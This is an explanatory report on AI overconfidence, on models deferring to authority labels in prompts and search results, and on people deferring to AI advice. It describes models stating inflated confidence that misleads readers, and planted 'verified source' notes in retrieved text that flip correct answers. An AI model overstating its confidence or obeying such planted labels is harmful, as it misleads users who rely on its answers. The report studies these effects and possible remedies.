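Raters who see one answer at a time can hardly avoid favoring confident ones, because calibration can only be judged over many answers. A rater will reasonably find "Canberra" more useful than "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra." This preference harms people who later read a wrong answer in the same confident tone.

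Reward models also favor answers that come with high confidence scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high and low confidence scores at random to the same answers, so the scores carried no information. All the reward models tested tended to rate an answer higher when its confidence score was high, though by different amounts. Models tuned with human feedback also stated too much confidence on every set of questions.

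However, the earlier paper *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that popular models tuned on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their internal probabilities. Both findings can hold because tuning had already made the internal probabilities less reliable, so stated confidence could be better than those and still be too high. Asking the model for several possible answers before it stated its confidence also improved calibration.

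Models may also sound too sure because of the order in which they write. After a model gives an answer, the words that most naturally follow are ones that support it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compare this to a person who feels surer of a choice after making it.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that models are less confident when they estimate their score separately from answering the questions. They gave models ten science questions at a time. In one version, the model answered them and estimated how many it had got right. In another, it only estimated how many it could get right, and answered in a separate conversation. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's calibration error was 30.6 points in the first version and 16.1 in the second, with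 nearly the same accuracy. But because separating the two mostly lowers confidence, it can worsen calibration where confidence was already about right. On college biology, where Llama 3 got about 90% of the questions right, it raised the model's calibration error from 5.0 points to 17.1.

Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an "expert" or a "layman". The models stated more confidence as experts, though their accuracy was about the same. A company that opens its chatbot's instructions with "You are a leading tax specialist" may therefore make it sound surer without improving its tax advice.

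### How sure models say they are

Sun, Li, Wang and Goette (2025) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in models and people. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions by applying simple logic to facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. For example, if Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami, then the answer to "Was Murakami influenced by Brautigan?" has to be yes. Five models answered the questions and gave the probability that their answers were right. They overestimated it by about 20 to 60 percentage points. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was 94%, but its accuracy was 35%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

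People answered a subset of 2,000 questions and were paid in a way that rewarded reporting their true confidence. They got 66% right and believed they had got 70%. On the same subset, GPT-4o got 68% right with a stated confidence of 94%, so it was about as accurate as people and more than six times as overconfident. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the five models, got 81% right with a stated confidence of 96%. Better models were less overconfident here mainly because their accuracy rose while their stated confidence hardly changed.

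The lower claims are more misleading than the high ones. According to a line that Sun and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's answers, the model was right about 80% of the time when it claimed to be 100% sure. Its accuracy fell by about 26 points for every 10-point drop in claimed confidence. Most people would read "90% sure" as a minor reservation, but on these questions the model was right only about 54% of the time when it claimed that level of confidence.

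Stated confidence was even less useful on a nursing exam. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Discarding every answer scored below 8 would have removed only four of the errors.

People can correct an estimate of their own score after doing a task. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots do the same. In one task, people and chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions written to be hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. They estimated their scores before and after each task, without learning which answers were right.

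| Task | Who | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognized about one of 20 sketches, then raised its estimate of its score to more than 14. ChatGPT did as well as people at the same game, but its estimate moved further from its actual score, while people's estimates moved closer to theirs. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel), the university's own article, reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust.

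The full results are more favorable to the models. Haiku's estimates of its own scores improved after both of the trivia tasks it took, and Sonnet underestimated its score on the trivia task in the table. On that task, people became so unsure that they estimated their scores at less than coin tosses would have earned. In 24 comparisons across five tasks, the models' estimates were closer than people's 13 times, about as close four times and further off seven times. So it is too broad to conclude that chatbots are more overconfident than people, even for models of that period.

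The tasks were also unusual. Oppenheimer told Bittel that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web, given a perfect answer and been perfectly calibrated. The findings therefore apply more to questions that a search can't settle.

On the study's trivia questions, most pairs of models tended to be overconfident on the same items, while people were overconfident on different ones. If someone checks one chatbot's answer against another's, the two may therefore agree because they share the same mistake.

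### From the model to the reader

Readers can't see a model's probabilities, so whether its confidence spreads depends on how they interpret its words. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues had 1,161 people answer ten of the yes-or-no questions and then revise their answers. One group got no new information. Another saw the answer of a model that the researchers picked at random for each question from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1. The third group also saw the model's stated confidence.

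| What people saw | Share right, before and after | Average confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 points |
| The model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| Its answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

The models made people about 6 or 7 points more accurate, after subtracting the small change in the first group. People's confidence rose by much more, so their overconfidence increased by about 4 points when they saw only the model's answer and about 8 points when they also saw its confidence. This is clear amplification compared with people without AI.

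The effect depended on the model's stated confidence. When it was above 90%, seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by about 10 points and left their overconfidence almost unchanged. When it was 90% or less, their accuracy fell by about 3 points, which may be chance, and their overconfidence rose by 13 points. Nearly all the harm came from questions the model did badly on. Showing people the model's confidence didn't protect them, since "85%" still sounds like a good reason to agree. People who started out unsure gained more accuracy and more overconfidence than people who started out sure. The experiment didn't test whether people carry the extra confidence over to questions they answer alone, as participants in the face experiment did with bias.

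Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only 59% or 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The text people read therefore conveyed little of the useful information in the models' internal confidence about which answers to trust.

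People also trusted the answers too much, especially on the multiple-choice questions. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers. But the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' internal confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so the same trust would be less misplaced on easier, everyday questions.

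They then varied how sure the explanations sounded, starting some with "I am sure" and others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They also used three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Since raters also tend to prefer longer answers, tuning may teach models to write in a way that makes people trust them regardless of accuracy.

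Wording also had a strong effect on trust. People trusted answers most when they came with "I am sure", less with "I am somewhat sure", and least with "I am not sure". This suggests that a chatbot could help by choosing wording that matches its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements people had made when the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's trust was much closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

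The participants did not give better answers themselves, though. On the multiple-choice questions, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. An honest "I am not sure" shows people when to look elsewhere, so it should help more when they can consult a textbook, a search engine or a colleague, which the participants could not do. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that worked this way, so the remedy still needs a proper trial.

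Showing a model's uncertainty helps when the estimate behind it is sound. Steyvers and colleagues chose the wording from internal probabilities that followed accuracy fairly well. Sun and colleagues found that adding the model's confidence made readers more overconfident, but they showed people the number that the model stated, which was far too high. A developer who simply tells a chatbot to "state your confidence" may therefore make its users worse calibrated than if it gave no confidence at all. Even good wording wouldn't deal with the confidence people gain when a chatbot agrees with them, or with any loss of their own willingness to say "I don't know".

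### From 4% to 59%

All the models in these experiments are old, and the best recent evidence concerns guessing. *AA-Omniscience*, a 2025 paper by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The firm reports a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is the share of wrong answers among all its responses that weren't correct. The other responses in that group are partial answers and admissions that the model doesn't know.

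Rates vary widely among leading models. In November, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, may also matter. Carbon's 11% rate was at high effort, while Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the model at 4% at medium effort.

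This spread shows that developers can build a leading model that usually declines when it lacks the answer, so a high rate of answering anyway reflects how they trained the model and what they chose to reward. It also means that nobody should apply the older findings to AI in general. An organization that replaces one model with another could change its staff's exposure to confident errors more than tenfold without noticing any difference in tone.

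The rate does not measure how much a model knows. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model with a high rate may still answer most questions correctly, because the rate leaves out all the questions that the model gets right.

Even the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis's current list often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, also the highest on the list. The net score is the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable got about 12% wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

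Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how much harm an error does. An imaginary careful model that gets 60% right and has a rate of 4% would be wrong on 1.6% of the questions. The net score subtracts one point for each error, which gives Fable 67 and the careful model about 58. With a three-point penalty, the careful model leads by about 55 to 43. A quiz team should choose Fable and a poisons hotline should probably choose the careful model, unless Fable abstains more when told about the higher penalty. Stating the threshold in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would test whether it does.

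Models are getting better on this test. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.1's accuracy at 67% and its net score at 43, so it was wrong on about 24% of the questions. Its successor has halved that error rate, even though the firm has since removed many questions that had become too easy.

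Developers' own figures are hard to compare with these. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same family, has a rate of 59% on the independent test. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests of different versions, but a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would expect the model to almost never make things up.

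The test also doesn't measure tone. It counts whether a model answers, but a model that warns the reader it is guessing does far less damage than one that states its guess flatly. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration should become a main target of both testing and training, particularly for AI agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, check or ask for help. For public information, the most useful test would repeat Sun and colleagues' experiment with current models, comparing readers of a model that guesses on 4% of the questions it can't answer with readers of one that guesses on 59%.

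## Do models themselves defer to sources that sound authoritative?

Most models tested will abandon a correct answer if given a line of text stating that an authority endorses a wrong one. This matters because developers connect models to search engines so that they can look things up instead of guessing, and their answers then depend on what the search returns and how readily they adopt it. Deferring to sources often helps, but anyone can write a label that claims authority, and the model processes that label as ordinary text.

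### How a label reaches the model

When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes a query, and a separate program runs it and pastes the results into the model's input next to the user's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave their models up to ten results per search, each with a title, some content and a web address. Results from other tools, such as a company database, arrive in much the same way.

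The program supplies the web address, but a phrase like "verified by the Ministry of Health" may come from the page itself, whose author can write anything. The model receives both in the same text. Unless it searches again, it can use only its training and the rest of the input to judge whether the ministry verified anything.

### One note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers and asked for a reply in one short sentence. They then added a note that read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the wrong option. Qwen3.5 correctly answered that there are ten chains in a furlong when it saw the question without the note, but answered eight when the note was added.

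To exclude ordinary mistakes, the researchers counted reversals only on questions a model had answered correctly without the note. They also tested a second message, in which the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer.

| Model | Correct answers reversed by the source's note | Effect of the expert user, compared with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 1% as large |
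| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | 75% as large |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | About the same |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 26% as large |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 19% as large |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | 85% as large |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | No increase in errors |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | Neither had an effect |

Gemini-3.1-Pro's results show that a capable model doesn't have to defer to a note like this. But the model got only about 3% of the questions wrong to begin with, so the test can't show whether it would accept a correction from a source that was right.

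Models were generally more likely to change their answers when a note sounded more authoritative. Kumar and Chopra used the same question and suggested the same wrong answer each time, varying only the wording of the note. In all five open-weight models (those anyone can download), "One source suggests" reversed the fewest answers and "According to the verified source" reversed the most. Gemma-4 answered wrongly 10% of the time with no note, about 13% with "One source suggests", 21% with "It is strongly suggested", and 66% or 67% when the note mentioned a verified source. Most of the increase therefore came from the claim that the source was verified, rather than from the suggestion itself.

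Four of the open models made fewer errors when Kumar and Chopra put the endorsement in a block formatted like a retrieved document instead of a bare note. The models gave the wrong answer 41% to 70% of the time, compared with 83% to 98% for the note. Even the lower rates are high for simple questions. The researchers didn't run a live search, where a model would usually see several pages, some of them correct.

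### Sources and users

Developers already train models to resist users who insist on something false. The results for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 suggest that a model can resist users and still defer to sources. An expert user hardly affected either model, while the verified source raised the share of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 79.6 for Grok-4.20.

Kumar and Chopra looked for the reason inside the open models. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers worked in four steps:

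1. They ran hundreds of questions through the model with and without the source's note, and averaged the activations in each case.
2. They subtracted one average from the other. The result is a "direction", which shows how the note shifts the activations.
3. They found a second direction in the same way for the expert user's message.
4. On each test question, they measured how far the activations lay along one of these directions and subtracted that part. The words in the prompt stayed the same.

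If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, the last step replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

In two dimensions, suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (5, 10). The component of *h* along *v* is 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11, so the step subtracts 11 × (0.6, 0.8) from *h* and leaves (−1.6, 1.2), the part of *h* at right angles to *v*.

If a single mechanism produced both kinds of deference, removing either direction should reduce both by similar amounts. In three models it didn't.

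| Model | Direction removed | Following the wrong source | Following the wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 points | −17 points |
| | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
| | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| | User | 0 | −34 |

Deference to sources and agreement with users separate most clearly in GPT-OSS. The separation is one-sided in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users as much as removing the user direction did. Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion from OLMo-2, because removing a control direction for the model's general assistant character also cut source deference by 70 points.

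The separation is only partial. The source and user directions are nearly parallel, with a similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. When Kumar and Chopra added a direction fitted on source endorsements to conversations in which a user kept repeating a false claim, the share in which GPT-OSS gave in rose from 39% to 91%. They suggest that most of the direction reflects that somebody has endorsed an answer and a small part depends on who it was, but they didn't isolate the two parts.

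The two original messages also differed in ways other than the speaker. For example, the user was only "pretty sure", and the messages came at different places in the prompt. A further test therefore used closely matched wording and shifted only the part of the activations that distinguished a source from a user. Shifting it towards "user" closed 55% to 61% of the gap between deference to a source and deference to a user. But the size of the gap depended heavily on the wording, so some of a source's apparent advantage over a user comes from phrasing. In GPT-OSS, the gap was 87 points when each endorsement was a direct note, 50 when the prompt named the speaker and then quoted the claim, and 39 when speaker and claim appeared as two labelled fields.

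### Does a higher rank count for more?

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) uses people with recognizable ranks instead of a vague "verified source". The study tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions from four datasets, one in algebra, one in law and two in medicine. After each question, one line said that a person thought the answer was, say, B, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The person held one of four ranks, which in medicine ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

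The clearest case is a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions. It got 54.3% right with no endorsement.

| Endorser | Change in accuracy when right | Change in accuracy when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

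The model scored 92% when a physician endorsed the right answer and 19% when a physician endorsed a wrong one. Wrong endorsements from physicians also raised the model's confidence in its answers, whereas wrong endorsements from people of lower rank reduced it. When a student endorsed the right answer, the model was less accurate than with no endorsement. Two Gemma models showed the same pattern with first-year students, as if a student's support were evidence against an answer.

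The overall pattern is less consistent than this case suggests. Qwen-2.5-14B and Phi-4 both became more accurate on algebra after wrong endorsements from any of the four ranks. Rank did affect Qwen's accuracy on the medical exam, which rose by 18 points after wrong endorsements from a first-year student and fell by 6 after wrong endorsements from a physician. For each of the three higher academic ranks, right and wrong endorsements changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by the same small amount, which suggests that the model reacted to the presence of the extra line rather than its content.

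These misfits may come from how the researchers collected answers. They compared the probabilities the models gave to the letters A to D, without letting the models write anything. Phi-4 scored 18% on algebra questions with five options, below the 20% expected from guessing, so this method probably missed much of what the model could do, and almost any line added to the prompt might have helped. The finding that "reasoning" models are just as susceptible also needs caution, because those models had no chance to work through the problem first.

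Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) partly fill that gap in a follow-up, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They again found that deference rose with medical rank, this time in three small models. They traced the correct answer through the models' layers and found that signs of it disappeared at a late layer, more completely when the endorser ranked higher. Letting the models reason in writing reversed only part of the effect.

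In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), all five models deferred more when several authorities endorsed the same claim, and more when the claim came after the question instead of before it. Tuning also seems to increase deference. With one authority and the claim placed last, the pretrained Llama-3.1 followed the wrong claim 60% of the time and the tuned version 85%. For Llama-3.0, the figures were 36% and 76%. This may be because tuning teaches models to use whatever the user supplies, including false endorsements.

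### Which sources get chosen

Search results often contradict each other, so a model has to weigh one source against another. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, built 7,440 such conflicts about invented people, places and products, so that a model couldn't settle them from its training. A prompt might contain two tables with different birth dates for the same fictional person, one from a civil registry and one from a social media account.

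Thirteen open models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. All the models favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect, which is surprising given the results on medical rank.

Many people would find this ranking sensible, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse it, even though repetition adds no evidence. Most models also rarely suspended judgement. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", the largest OLMo-2 model gave it a probability of 0.2%, with or without named sources.

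A model's answers about which sources are credible are a poor predictor of its behavior. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model identified one source as more credible but leaned significantly towards the other when resolving a conflict.

Song and colleagues tested whether models prefer some real websites over others. Twelve models searched for products, hotels and academic papers in response to 4,822 requests. Another model judged how many of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. All 12 models favored some sites over others that offered equally suitable items. Ten favored Booking.com, for instance, and half avoided Expedia.

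The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of the two. The models chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time when it came from a favored site and the better item came from a disfavored one. The median was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both were neutral. Swapping the site labels on identical items also changed how often the models chose them, so the name itself had an effect.

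Song and colleagues found two likely reasons why models prefer some sites over others. In a training experiment, models learned to prefer a site when it appeared more often with the better item, because they had come to treat its name as a sign of quality. When a result left out something the user had asked about, models could also make assumptions based on the site's reputation. Supplying the missing details weakened the preference, and so did a prompt warning against such assumptions.

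Different models mostly favor the same sources. Song and colleagues found this for the most common websites, and *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that source preferences are strongest in large models and correlate across models. So a second chatbot's recommendation may not independently confirm the first one's.

Naming a source can also make models agree less with a claim. In Germani and Spitale (2025), *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, four models rated their agreement with 4,800 short statements on contested topics, under ten descriptions of the author. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writing model and rating model. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model,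 by about 6 points overall and 24 on international politics.

DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when told that "a person" had written it and 0% when told that the author was Chinese. Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, so it was rating whether the argument suited its author rather than the argument itself. Germani and Spitale call the drop in agreement an anti-Chinese bias because only the author's stated nationality had changed. Effects on other topics were often only a few points.

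### Famous papers

Researchers can directly compare how models and people cite by hiding the references in a published paper and asking a model to fill them in. People already cite famous papers more than obscure ones, partly because they are famous. If models favor famous papers even more than people do, they amplify this human bias.

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested which references GPT-4 would suggest for 166 machine-learning papers. The real papers it suggested had a median of 1,326 more citations than the ones the human authors had chosen. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

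*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), a larger study covering many fields, collected about 275,000 references suggested by GPT-4o for 10,000 papers. Among those that matched a real publication, about 90% were in the most-cited tenth of their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among references chosen by humans.

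Only about 43% of the suggestions matched a real publication. Discarding the rest leaves mostly famous papers, because a model is more likely to get their details right. To allow for this, the researchers compared the real suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most-cited human references, and the gap remained. Even so, some of the preference may arise because famous papers appear in the training data thousands of times, and not because the model treats fame as a sign of quality.

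Newer models also favor highly cited papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real references from ten models had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, in fields where the median paper has 50 to 100. This comparison overstates how much the models amplify human bias, because human authors also cite papers with far more citations than the median.

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by removing single sentences from 1,746 recent papers on language processing and having six models write replacements with the same number of references. Some models chose papers with up to about 4.5 times as many citations as the papers humans had chosen. The gap was largest when the sentence endorsed the cited work and much smaller when the sentence criticized it.

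The replacements were also less critical. People used 19% of their citations to disagree with a paper or contrast it with their own, while the models did so with 11% to 17% of theirs. When the human sentence was critical, the model's version endorsed the cited work in 12% to 31% of cases. Live web search barely changed GPT-5.1's tone. So a student who drafts a literature review with one of these models may read about more famous papers and see fewer objections to them.

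Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models chose such papers in at most 1.6%. This was a clear benefit, though the models increased another kind of favoritism.

### Isn't it sensible to trust experts?

In general it is, for a model as much as for a person. Suppose a model's own evidence makes it 80% likely that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus and 20% likely that it is a moon of Saturn. A reference work that is right 90% of the time says Saturn. The odds in favor of Uranus fall from 4 to 1 to

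4 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 4 to 9,

or about 31%, so the model should switch. It would be wrong in this case, but switching under those conditions would make it right more often over many questions.

Now suppose that somebody merely typed "verified source" and would have been equally likely to name either planet, whichever was correct. The endorsement then carries no information and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If a share *g* of such labels are genuine and the rest are empty, the model should switch only when

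4 × (0.5 − 0.4*g*) / (0.5 + 0.4*g*) < 1,

which means that *g* has to be above 75%. The right amount of deference therefore depends on how often labels of that kind are true, and a label that costs nothing to write won't stay reliable for long once people gain by writing it.

In Mammen and colleagues' study, a right endorsement from a physician added 38.1 points to DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and a wrong one took away 35.6. By a similar calculation, following physicians improves its accuracy if they are right more than about 48% of the time. If they were right 90% of the time, its accuracy would rise from 54% to about 85%, and training it to ignore physicians would lose that gain.

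Models err when they treat a bare assertion of expertise like a real credential. A reader can check a claim that appears on a named agency's own website, but not one credited to an unnamed "verified source". Kumar and Chopra's note gave the models nothing to check, yet it reversed answers that seven of the eight had got right on their own. Their experiment didn't include a genuine, checkable credential for comparison, so it can't show how well the models would distinguish the two. The models also had to reply in one short sentence, which left little room for the best answer, that the note says Saturn but Ophelia is a moon of Uranus.

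### Removing deference from the inside

If a direction in the activations controls source deference, a developer could remove it from the finished model. Kumar and Chopra tried this with a direction fitted on both right and wrong endorsements. On trivia, removing it reduced how often Qwen3.5 followed the wrong source from 42.7% to 5.2%. The rate fell less in OLMo-2 (83% to 53%), OLMo-3.1 (83% to 64%) and GPT-OSS (60% to 44%), and barely changed in Gemma-4.

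Steering a model away from sycophancy gives limited protection against deference to sources. In the three models that Kumar and Chopra tested, the standard steering technique reduced agreement with a source that was wrong by only 3 to 17 points.

The tests showed no loss of accuracy on general knowledge or mathematics, but they were small enough to miss a drop of 6 points or more. Some of the recoveries were also doubtful. In one, OLMo-3.1 wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959 and then added a tag with the correct year, 1961, and the scoring program counted this as a success. More importantly, the experiment didn't check whether the models still accepted correct sources, so a model that rejected every source would have scored just as well.

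Results differ on whether an average direction works at all. Mammen and colleagues built theirs by subtracting the activations for answers in a high-schooler's style from those for answers in a professor's style. Removing this direction brought accuracy back towards normal when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Joswin and colleagues found that an averaged correction did little to restore the correct answer. The two studies used different models and built the direction differently, so neither settles the question. Only people with access to a model's internals can use this method, which rules out most organizations that rent a chatbot from a large developer.

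Retraining can be more selective. Schuster and colleagues trained models to give less weight to repetition, which reduced its effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources. This is closer to what a public information service needs, because a claim's source is a better reason to believe it than repetition is.

A service can also change how it labels sources. The program that fetches a page has the page's address, so it could name the site in a fixed place and mark everything in the page, including any statement that it has been verified, as a claim from the page itself. The experiments here didn't test this. Kumar and Chopra propose testing remedies by varying who makes a claim and, separately, whether the claim is true. A good remedy would make a model reject more false claims without making it reject more true ones.

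## Why do people defer to an AI answer, and when is it reasonable?

People defer to AI partly because it's often sensible. If a system is right more often than you are, it will usually be right when you disagree with it. But people follow its wrong answers almost as readily as its right ones, because both can come with a friendly tone or a page of visible reasoning. Payment and feedback make people more selective, though in experiments so far they still accept most of the bad advice they ask for.

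### The case for deference

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, a person does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Only the AI is right on 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the questions, and only the person is right on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, so they disagree on 44%. The AI is right in 32/44, or about 73%, of those disagreements.

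If their errors overlap, the 73% changes, but someone who knows only the two success rates should still go with the AI every time. The AI scores 20 percentage points higher, so in every 100 questions, the ones only the AI gets right outnumber the ones only the person gets right by 20.

Suppose a person scores 60% on a set of questions by knowing a fifth of the answers for certain and tossing a coin for the rest, while an AI scores 80% on both groups of questions. Copying the AI every time gives a score of 80%, but keeping the known answers and copying the rest gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84%. A sensible person therefore defers often, but less on familiar topics and less to an AI that makes many mistakes. Researchers can test for this by checking whether people defer less when the advice is bad.

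### Advice that was nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and Step 3.5 Flash, the language model that supplied the advice, got nearly all the questions wrong. Some participants had access to the model's answers and others didn't, and everyone could say "I don't know".

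In the first experiment, people suspended judgement on 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. Three larger experiments added payment for half of the groups, in which participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

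| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know", without AI and with it | Correct, without AI and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3, with reminders of the payment | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4, with advice shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

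Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without payment, people without AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 on a 100-point scale, and people with AI reported 75.9. If we read that scale as a percentage chance of being right, AI increased overconfidence from about 2 points to about 66.

In the unpaid groups of Study 2, people answered 55% of questions wrongly without AI and 89% with it. Of that 34-point increase, 16 points came from fewer "I don't know" answers and 18 from fewer right answers. So besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI must have led some people to give up a right answer that they knew or could have worked out.

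Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, paid participants got more answers right and asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this, as payment raised that willingness by a few points with or without AI. Even so, the averages imply that a paid participant with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without it.

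People also deferred when they hadn't asked for advice. In Study 4, the model's answer appeared next to every question, like a generated summary above search results, and unpaid participants almost never said "I don't know". Payment raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, so some people were willing to overrule an answer already on the screen.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. They connect this to "epistemia", a term that *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses for plausible language taking the place of evaluation. A simpler possible explanation is that the participants trusted the AI too much, since someone who believes the advice has no reason to say "I don't know". The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

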